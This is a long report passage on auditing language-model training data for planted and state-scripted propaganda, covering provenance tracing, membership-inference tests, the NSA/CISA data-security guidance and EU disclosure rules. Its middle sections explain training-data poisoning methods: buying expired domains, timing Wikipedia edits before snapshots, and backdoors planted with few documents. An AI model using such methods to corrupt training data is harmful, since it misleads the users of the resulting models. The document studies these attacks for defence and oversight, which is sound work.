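No program could read all of that for every answer, so the developers built an index called a suffix array in advance. It works like a sorted list with one entry for every token in the corpus, and each entry is the text from that token onwards. Sorting puts every occurrence of "laboratories in Ukraine" together, just as a dictionary groups words with the same beginning. To find them, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 repetitions are enough for trillions of entries.

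Here is an invented example. Suppose someone asks an OLMo model about the causes of the war in Ukraine, and its 200-token answer includes the false claim that "the Pentagon ran a network of military biological laboratories in Ukraine". OLMoTrace would process the answer in five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the corpus. It ignores runs that continue past the end of a sentence or sit inside a longer match. Here it might find "a network of military biological laboratories in Ukraine".
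2. It keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of words, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, which makes ten in this case. A stock phrase such as "one of the main reasons for" would drop out.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores how much distinctive wording each one shares with the question and answer.

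The first three steps, which do most of the work, take about 4.5 seconds on a single server with 40 terabytes of disk space.

The auditor can then read the documents and, for most web pages, see the original address. The ten documents for this phrase might include an RT article, five blogs that reprinted it, two forum posts and two fact-checks that quote the claim to refute it. That would show that Russian state media's wording was in the training data, mostly through copies that a blocklist of state domains would miss. The auditor could also search the index to count the documents that mention the laboratories, and read a sample to estimate how many call the story false. This would give the claim's share of the text about the laboratories, and that kind of share seems to be the best measure of dose in the experiments with planted text.

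The tool's main weakness is that it finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each changed name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. A translated or reworded propaganda article could escape detection in the same way.

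### Whether the passage caused the answer

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer. In the example, the two fact-checks match the answer as closely as the RT article does, although training on them should have made the model less likely to repeat the claim. The model might also have learned the story from hundreds of documents that word it differently, in which case deleting the RT article would not change the answer.

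A causal claim is about what the model would have answered if a document had been missing from its training data. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. For a document *d* and an answer *a*, the estimate is

influence of *d* on *a* ≈ g(*a*) · H⁻¹ · g(*d*)

Here g(*d*) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's weights, and g(*a*) is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The document probably supported the answer if the two directions broadly agree, and probably worked against it if they conflict. A fact-check could therefore get a negative score even though it contains the matching phrase. The matrix H corrects for how sensitive the model's training error is to changes in each weight.

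For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also have to compute g(*d*) for every document, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes storing the full result as infeasible for large models. *LoRIF* (2026) scored at most 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, for a model with 70 billion parameters. OLMo 2's training data has more than 800 times as many documents. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only their fine-tuning data.

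The extra cost does not guarantee a better result. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that plain BM25 search beats these methods at finding the supporting documents on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. To save money, an auditor could use text search to pick a few thousand candidates and estimate influence only for those, but this would miss documents that make the same claim in other words.

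Open data also lets researchers repeat part of a model's training with different text and measure the effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training in its original order, replacing 0.135 percent of the text with documents of their own. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's released model, so they had to train only one new model. They were studying how well tests can detect training text, but an auditor could use the same method to remove every document that matches Russian state media and see which answers change. The result would apply directly only to a small model and to one late stage of training.

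### The political content of Olmo 3's data

An auditor can also measure the balance of a whole corpus, as Ceron and colleagues did when they compared training data with models' political positions. They drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They skipped code and mathematics, and then removed text that was not in English. Two medium-sized language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral documents included centrist ones and those with no political content.

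| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Intermediate stage | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than two to one in the pretraining data of the other two model families, Falcon and Pythia.

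The labels are only moderately accurate. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. It also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, because only 6 percent of the pretraining sample got a political label. But even an error rate of 2 percent would account for about a third of those labels. The direction of the imbalance is more certain, because a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning material in three of the four pretraining datasets.

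The researchers measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They presented each statement 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions, and scored both the answers and the training documents on the same eight policy issues. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, which suggests that the assistant's positions formed mainly in pretraining. However, base models answer such questions less consistently.

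The correlations in the table are high, but each uses only eight issues, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The pretraining datasets of the three model families also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Olmo 3's positions would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results do not establish causation.

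Left and right are also the wrong labels for detecting state influence. An RT article attacking NATO could count as either, and a Xinhua report on the grain harvest would probably count as neutral. An audit has to identify who wrote the text, as Waight and colleagues did for the Chinese part of CulturaX by comparing documents with known government scripts. The same method would work on Olmo 3's data.

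### Testing a closed model

An outsider without the training data can still test whether a model reproduces a known text, as Llama did with an RT article. But models reproduce very little of their training data, even when many newspapers have printed the same article.

For texts that a model cannot recite, researchers have developed statistical tests, known as membership inference, to estimate whether the model was trained on them. Training on a document slightly raises the probability the model assigns to its tokens, so the tests look for documents with unusually high probabilities. The tester needs access to those probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot does not display.

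Some of these tests once looked impressive because of a flaw in the benchmarks. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the text a model had been trained on, and articles from after the start of 2023 as the text it had not. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple word-counting program could tell the two groups apart without using a model, because writing about 2023 uses different words. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues stopped partway through the training of Pythia, a family of open models, and compared text the models had already seen with text due later in the same shuffled order. None of six published tests did significantly better than guessing.

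Banaei and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest error rates. They paired similar documents and randomly inserted one of each pair into OLMo 2 1B's training data. Their main comparison used 4,832 inserted documents that were new to the model and appeared once. In 85 percent of these pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's, so training clearly left a trace. But the gain was usually too small to identify a particular document. Tests that used only the model caught at most 1.6 percent of the documents it had been trained on, when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of those it hadn't.

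Comparing the model with the Allen Institute's otherwise identical one raised the figure to 3.8 percent, and adjusting for the noise in each document raised it to 8.8 percent. Nobody outside a closed developer has such a comparison model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes attacks that use many specially trained comparison models. In typical training conditions, even these attacks ranked a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

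A positive result can therefore mislead. If only two in every thousand documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of those flagged at the 3.8 percent detection rate would be false alarms. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) adds that a test may flag a document because the model trained on a near-copy. The difference matters less to someone tracing propaganda, since a reprint makes the same claims, but a positive result cannot show that a developer copied text from a sanctioned site.

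A negative result is even less informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular TASS article was in the training data. The 3.8 percent test comes back negative for 96.2 percent of documents in the training data and 99 percent of documents outside it, so a negative result should lower the auditor's estimate only to 49.3 percent.

Repetition makes detection easier. In a smaller set of scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues detected 6 percent of those the model was trained on once, 41 percent of those repeated four times and 79 percent of those repeated eight times. A document's effect fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the 50-billion-token stage kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end.

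Testing a collection is much easier than testing one document, because small gains add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. They needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier saved version of the model as the comparison.

This method could suit state media, which publish thousands of similar articles, but the auditor would need matching articles that were certainly not in the training data. In the experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had left out also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers, and this shift was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. A TASS article that was not in the training data could therefore look as if it had been. A newspaper investigating the use of its own work could compare published articles with unpublished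 drafts, but an auditor has no such drafts from TASS. Using articles from after the model's training cutoff would bring back the flaw in the Wikipedia benchmark.

Publishers can also mark their text in advance to make it easier to detect. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73.4 percent with 1 percent false positives, for a 7-billion-parameter model and an injection rate of 10 percent. Marking cannot help with propaganda already online, although a state could mark its own articles to find out whether they had reached a model.

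### Whether openness helps the people planting text

A developer that publishes its corpus and filters lets propagandists test their material before planting it. Graf and colleagues ran their planted comments through Olmo 3's filtering tools, and anyone else could do the same. An operator could also search the published corpus to see which articles got in, then write more like them. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their own findings could help someone manipulate a model's politics, but still argue for more openness about training data.

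Rehearsal did little to help Graf and colleagues get more comments through the filters. It might help more with whole pages, because Olmo 3's quality classifier favours explanatory answers, which are easy to imitate. But the information is about a year out of date when it appears, and publishing a corpus cannot help anyone change a model already trained on it. Operators can also check, without any developer's help, whether Common Crawl has saved their pages.

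Secrecy has not worked especially well either, since commercial models with closed training data have memorised Chinese official phrases. Researchers found much of the evidence about state text in training data by searching public archives and corpora. The benefits of publishing a corpus and its general filters therefore seem to outweigh the risks. The case for withholding rules is better when they target a particular operation, because the operators could change their wording or move to a new domain as soon as they saw them. Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to propaganda. Liu and colleagues note that a tool like theirs makes copyrighted and personal material in the training data easier to find.

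### What an inspector could check in confidence

An inspector who saw the data under a duty of confidentiality could avoid most of this trade-off. The inspector could search a text index for known state articles instead of using membership tests, then count how many got through each filter and how often the developer repeated them in training. Access to blocklists, licensing contracts and post-training instructions would help the inspector work out whether a slant came from the web or from the developer. The developer could also train two small models, one with the state text and one without, and let the inspector compare their answers. The index would cost little by the standards of AI companies, as OLMoTrace needs only one server for 4.6 trillion tokens.

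The inspector would have to trust the company to hand over the complete corpus. Memorisation tests could provide a partial check, because if the finished model reproduced a long article that was missing from the index, that would suggest the corpus was incomplete. The public would have to trust the inspector, since it would see only the conclusions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised outside audits, but apparently not of their training data, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that an external auditor should assess whether those controls work. The risks named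 are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the auditors' task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Neither account mentions training data or influence operations.

An auditor might still examine the data if a company chose to include data screening in its own controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Desai also warns that an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and still issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair.

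Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. If the companies want auditors to look for planted or state-scripted text, they could include data screening in the January standards.

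## Data as a supply chain: the joint guidance of the NSA, CISA and allied agencies

A company that wanted to include data screening in its January standards could start from *AI Data Security* (2025). The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence service, wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *AI Data Security* treats data as something an organisation gets from suppliers, any of whom may have tampered with it or passed on data that someone else had tampered with.

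The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, federal departments and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations often work with their own records or with data from a few known suppliers. Much of the advice is less suited to developers who pretrain language models on data from the web.

### What the agencies recommend

The guidance covers three areas of risk. Data may already be bad when it arrives from a supplier. Someone may deliberately alter it or plant false information in it. The data a system handles in daily use may also drift away from the data it learned from, which makes the system less accurate even without an attack.

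Most of the ten general practices are ordinary computer security, such as encrypting files and wiping old drives, but three bear directly on provenance. Under the guidance, organisations should use reliable and, where possible, "authoritative" sources, and log the data's path through their systems in a record that people can add to but not rewrite. They should also detect changes with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file, and whoever creates or revises a dataset should sign it digitally.

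The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier could truthfully certify this without ever having looked for planted text. The agencies ask more of curators, the people who compile datasets. When curators publish a dataset, they should certify, as best they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Such a certificate would mean very little for a web corpus, because nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the documents.

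### How a hash check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit code, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Suppose a curator compiles a list of a million news articles for training, including the state news agency's story about the border dispute. Copyright prevents the curator from handing out the articles, so developers have to download them from the original sites.

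1. The curator downloads each article, reviews it and computes its hash.
2. The curator publishes a list of web addresses and hashes, and signs the list with a private key that nobody else has.
3. Six months later, a developer checks the signature with the curator's public key. If it is valid, the list came from the curator and nobody has altered it.
4. The developer downloads each article and recomputes its hash.
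5. If the two hashes match, the developer keeps the article. If they differ, the developer discards it.

If the news agency has since rewritten the story to place the border elsewhere, the hashes differ and the new version is excluded. The hashes need a signature because an attacker who broke into the curator's website could otherwise replace them too.

A hash check fails whether a page has a new advertisement or a rewritten paragraph. News pages change almost constantly, so the curator would have to hash only the text of each article, and the developer would have to extract that text with the same program the curator used.

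### Expired domains and timed edits

The agencies took their main examples of attacks on web data from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied ten image datasets that consisted of web addresses, most of them with captions. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and the next buyer can put anything at the listed addresses. Researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator who listed an address and the developer who later downloads from it see different content.

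In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large datasets by buying expired domains for about $60 a year. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

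A hash check stops this attack, since a replacement image has a different hash, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. A developer who applied the check would have discarded 62 percent of the available images. Yet the researchers found only one domain in that dataset with both a new owner and visibly different images, and there a speculator was showing advertisements. Websites had presumably resized or re-encoded most of the other images that no longer matched.

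Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia that a hash check does not stop. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and developers train on these copies instead of the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they do, the published copy keeps the vandalism. The researchers analysed past edits, without making any of their own, and estimated that someone who timed edits well could get changes into 6.5 percent of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied.

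The NSA and its partners repeat the 6.5 percent figure but leave out the researchers' warning that account bans and limits on editing would probably keep anyone from reaching it.

The hash check does not detect the false edit because the edit is already in the copy that Wikipedia publishes. Wikipedia would compute any hash from the altered article, so a match shows only that the developer's copy is identical to the published one. The check also misses a planted comment that is already on a page when the curator visits.

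Wikipedia could remedy this by holding each copy back for a day and applying its trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90 percent of bad edits in that time, compared with 50 percent in the first five minutes. The published copy would then contain a fifth as many of them. Waiting works less well in languages with few editors, and it does little against edits that look reasonable. An operator such as the Social Design Agency, which planned to edit 100 articles a month, would presumably prefer edits that volunteers leave alone.

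### Why authentic propaganda passes

Hashes, signatures and provenance records do not show whether an article is true. The central claim of RT's article about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine is false, but if RT had signed the article, a curator's hash of it would match the developer's, the signature would be valid, and the provenance record would correctly give the publisher, the date and the method of collection.

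Hashes and signatures establish a text's integrity (nobody has changed it) and origin (who signed it), but they provide no evidence that it is true. The agencies acknowledge this for content credentials, which are signed records attached to a picture or other file. They quote a description according to which such metadata alone cannot show whether the content is "true".

A training corpus could contain only authentic, accurate articles and still present just one side of a war. The agencies recommend training data that represents all the relevant information on a topic, but hashes and signatures cannot measure whether it does.

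Some of the agencies' other advice could favour state media. In a country without a free press, the "authoritative" sources are mostly official ones. State outlets can also sign everything they publish, while a Russian blogger who criticises the war has good reason to stay anonymous. A developer who preferred signed text would therefore increase governments' share of the corpus, as independent publishers already do when they block crawlers.

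For web crawls, the agencies consider judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommend looking for consensus. They suggest, for example, trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This test is sensible against a lone attacker, who would have to take over many sites. A state that scripts the news can easily meet it, because dozens of newspapers may print the same article on the same day. A developer could count owners instead of websites, so that the Pravda network would count as one source, but official Chinese phrases could still pass because they also appear on the sites of companies with no link to the propaganda authorities.

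The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This is consistent with the experiments in which true statements limited the effect of false ones. The approach is poorly suited to backdoors, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments extra clean text barely changed the number of planted documents needed to create one.

Finally, the agencies suggest distinguishing attacks from drift by how quickly the data changes, since an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. They had operational data in mind, but in a training corpus this rule would miss most state influence, because censorship and state-run news change the mix of text over many years.

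### What provenance records are good for

A provenance record can show that an article came from RT, though not that it is false. If every document keeps its publisher, address and date, a developer can filter, label or give less weight to whole groups of sources. Recording these facts is better than recording someone's verdict on them. When State Media Monitor relabelled the US Agency for Global Media, a developer who had stored only the word "independent" would have had to start again, while one who had stored outlets and dates could have applied each label to the right years.

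If a chatbot starts to repeat a false story, the developer can also use provenance records to look up which documents contain it, when they entered the corpus and how many times the model trained on them.

The most valuable use of provenance records may be a recall, as when a carmaker traces a faulty part. Suppose investigators expose a network of 200 propaganda sites in 2027. A developer searches its records and finds 30,000 pages from those sites in two corpora, which it used to train three models. Without these records, it would not know which models to test. Although it cannot remove the pages from the models' weights, it can test the three models on the network's claims, leave the pages out of the next corpus, block the sites in web search and warn customers who have built products on the models.

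A recall that searches for an article's hash would miss many reprints unless the developer also compared wording. The hash matches only exact copies, so the search would miss a blog post that reprints the article with one added line of introduction.

Records can serve this purpose even if some propaganda gets into the data. INSS, an Israeli think tank, argued in July 2026 that the people responsible for government AI systems should assume that some poisoning will succeed. It considers perfect trust in data unrealistic and would settle for knowing where data came from, how much confidence it deserves and what to do when that confidence proves misplaced.

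Hashes could also make confidential inspections more reliable. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks against sound-recognition models, proposes signing the data at each stage of training and summarising the dataset with a Merkle tree. To build one, a program hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any document changes that final hash. Proving that a particular document is in a corpus of 10 billion takes only about 34 hashes.

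A developer could publish the final code before training without revealing any text. An inspector could later use that code to confirm that the corpus the developer handed over was the one it had committed to. The developer could still have trained the model on something else, so the inspector would also need evidence from the training run.

### Bills of materials and metadata standards

Software companies track their suppliers with a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. When engineers find a flaw in a component, the company can look up which of its products contain it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA wrote in 2023 that such lists should cover AI models and their data. The G7 countries' cyber security agencies published a first outline of such a list for AI in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on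 Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a detailed list of minimum contents the next May.

The list has ten fields for each dataset, including a hash, a licence and the data's provenance. The provenance field covers which organisations contributed data, how they collected it, and any later processing or labelling. Another group of fields records which earlier model a developer started from. A customer would need this information in a recall.

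A single entry describes a whole dataset, which is too coarse for pretraining data. A developer could fill in "web crawling" as the collection method, name Common Crawl, list the filtering tools and give the hash of the finished file. Even with all of this correct, a customer would not know whether state media made up 0.1% or 10% of the text. The field for sensitive data covers personal, copyrighted and national security material, but not government control of the source. Developers could add the missing information under statistical properties, for example by giving the number of documents from each major domain. The EU's mandatory summary of training data already includes similar information.

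The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a similar set of standard fields in 2024, covering a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. The fields suit a dataset that one company sells to another, because the seller can fill them in and the buyer can hold the seller to the answers, but a web crawl has no seller to do this. Companies can also use the fields internally without publishing them, so outsiders can't easily tell how widely they are used.

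Content credentials work on single files instead of whole datasets. Members of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed the technical standard behind them mainly for images, video and audio. Text is harder, because copying a paragraph leaves the credential behind. Programs that extract plain text from web pages for training also drop it, unless their developers change them to keep the signature. Removing duplicates can also discard signed text, since the surviving copy may be an unsigned reprint. Publishers would gain little from signing articles for training purposes until developers kept the signatures, and developers have little reason to do so while few articles are signed.

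Even the much simpler step of publishing hashes has spread unevenly. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators of the ten datasets they studied, six began to include hashes of the image contents. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Two older datasets had included hashes for years, but most of the programs people used to download them never checked the hashes.

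### Billions of unsigned pages

Cost is a weak reason not to use these methods on the web. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl would need about 70 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone.

As the agencies point out, nobody reviewed the pages of a crawl before the crawler saved them, so there is no approved version for a hash to protect. Common Crawl could hash each page on arrival to reveal any later tampering with the archive, but this would protect Pravda pages just as well as Reuters reports.

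The comparison with software also fails because governments do not agree on what counts as propaganda, whereas engineers can usually agree that a component has a security flaw. The maker of a flawed component can issue a corrected version, but there is no corrected version of a false article that a developer could install in a trained model. The nearest equivalent to a public database of software flaws is an exclusion list such as Tilde's.

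The agencies acknowledge that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that prescribing exact methods is impractical. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists. Almost every large language model depends on such data, so in practice this advice means leaving pretraining to companies with the resources to check it, and asking those companies for evidence that their filters work.

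The agencies' case is much stronger for smaller collections. A ministry might fine-tune a model on 50,000 of its own reports, or connect a chatbot to its internal archive. Each report has a known author, there are few enough to sign, and the next hash check would reveal any change made by an outsider or a disloyal employee. Because the ministry wrote the reports itself, it mostly needs to know that they are unchanged. The same methods suit the data that AI companies use in post-training, which comes largely from staff, contractors and named suppliers. The agencies specifically recommend signing this data.

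### From advice to obligation

The joint guidance is advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that the intended readers are "encouraged" to review the guidance, which the agencies have apparently not revised since. The G7 list is also voluntary, and it states that a bill of materials does little for security unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as programs that scan for known flaws. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the list could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

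ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, adopted a formal European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December 2025. Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain and documenting data. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that does not oblige companies to follow it. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. A customer can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

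ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone introduces malicious data to compromise a system. A flood of articles aimed at chatbots would fit this definition, but state newspapers that publish for their own readers would not, however much they shift a model's answers.

The clearest step towards binding rules is in American defence law. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, including the data used to develop them. The framework must cover data poisoning in the supply chain, and the Pentagon must then write its requirements into the rules for contractors. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development. The companion provision, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide AI security policy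 within 180 days and a report on gaps by 31 August 2026.

Contractors may wait a long time for the new requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework. Congress wants the Pentagon to build on its existing certification scheme for contractors' cyber security, which took years to finalise. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase in July 2026, and the DoD CIO, the department's technology office, lists the scheme as paused in its first phase.

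If the requirements take effect, they could also affect civilian models, because a developer that sells the Pentagon a general-purpose model would probably not pretrain a separate one for everyone else. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of next year's defence act also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the programme covered planted text, one developer's discovery could prompt others to search their own training data.

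## Laws that require disclosure of training data: the European Union and California

Developers can ignore the agencies' advice, but the European Union and California have made some disclosure compulsory. The EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has done so since January 2026. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for copyright holders and consumers, and neither requires developers to say whether a government controls a source. Readers cannot yet learn from the summaries how much state media went into the big commercial models, or whether material from a propaganda network did.

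### What the EU template asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even a free and open one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training but not the pages a chatbot retrieves while answering.

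The developer first gives the types of data (text, images, audio or video), the latest date of collection, the languages, and the amount of each type in one of three ranges. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens. The template then asks for different details depending on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names and links to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type. Copies of Common Crawl belong here.
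- **Licensed data:** the developer says only whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders and which types of data they cover.
- **Other private datasets:** the developer names the main ones if they are publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **The developer's own crawling:** the developer names its crawlers, explains their purpose and behaviour, gives the months of collection and describes the kinds of sites. It also lists the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
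- **User data and synthetic data:** the developer says whether it used either, and names the AI models that generated any synthetic data if they are on the market.

The developer must also explain how it respects publishers' opt-outs and removes illegal content. The template doesn't cover other filtering decisions, so a developer that filters out legal propaganda sites doesn't have to disclose that.

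Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need a summary by 2 August 2027. Their developers may leave gaps if they no longer have the information, but must justify the gaps. A company that modifies someone else's model needs to describe only the data it added.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

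### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dates from 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market.

| What the template asks for | Answer from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl, without saying which crawls |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but "other", with a note about broad partnerships |
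| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most-used domains | Categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", with no names |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" automated filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

The answer about domains does not provide the list of names requested in the template. It also does not mention news, so readers cannot tell whether news sites fall under "general-interest sites" or whether a state news agency counts as a government resource.

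The crawling period starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so the data presumably includes pages that someone else saved. In its disclosure under the Californian law, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018.

OpenAI was more specific about piracy, saying it used the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when excluding sites. If it uses a list of state propaganda sites, it could name that list too.

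Some smaller developers reveal much more. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five documents they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models got the best marks, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3, a small open model, did particularly well on public data sources. A Microsoft document for Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information.

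Readers may learn little about sources even when the grade is good. Bria AI's image generator got a B+ and an A partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

In January, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Several appeared just before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, is dated 29 July. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, continued the count. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl hadn't said which version.

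The latest count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* is 80 summaries found and 46 models without one. Most of the large American developers' summaries get a C or C+ for transparency, and OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's get a D+ for usefulness. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's got only a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

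The numbers are approximate because there is no official register of summaries, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Maynard collects the summaries and found some by working backwards from model documentation. Nobody outside the companies verifies the answers in the summaries.

The Commission has begun to use its powers, mainly on security and copyright. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. A company that ignores a request gets another, and then risks a fine.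 The Commission has apparently not fined anyone over a summary yet.

### Looking for state media in a complete summary

Better enforcement would help somewhat, because a properly completed template would contain some of the relevant information. Large state outlets publish so much that they would appear on most lists of top domains, but a network of small sites might not.

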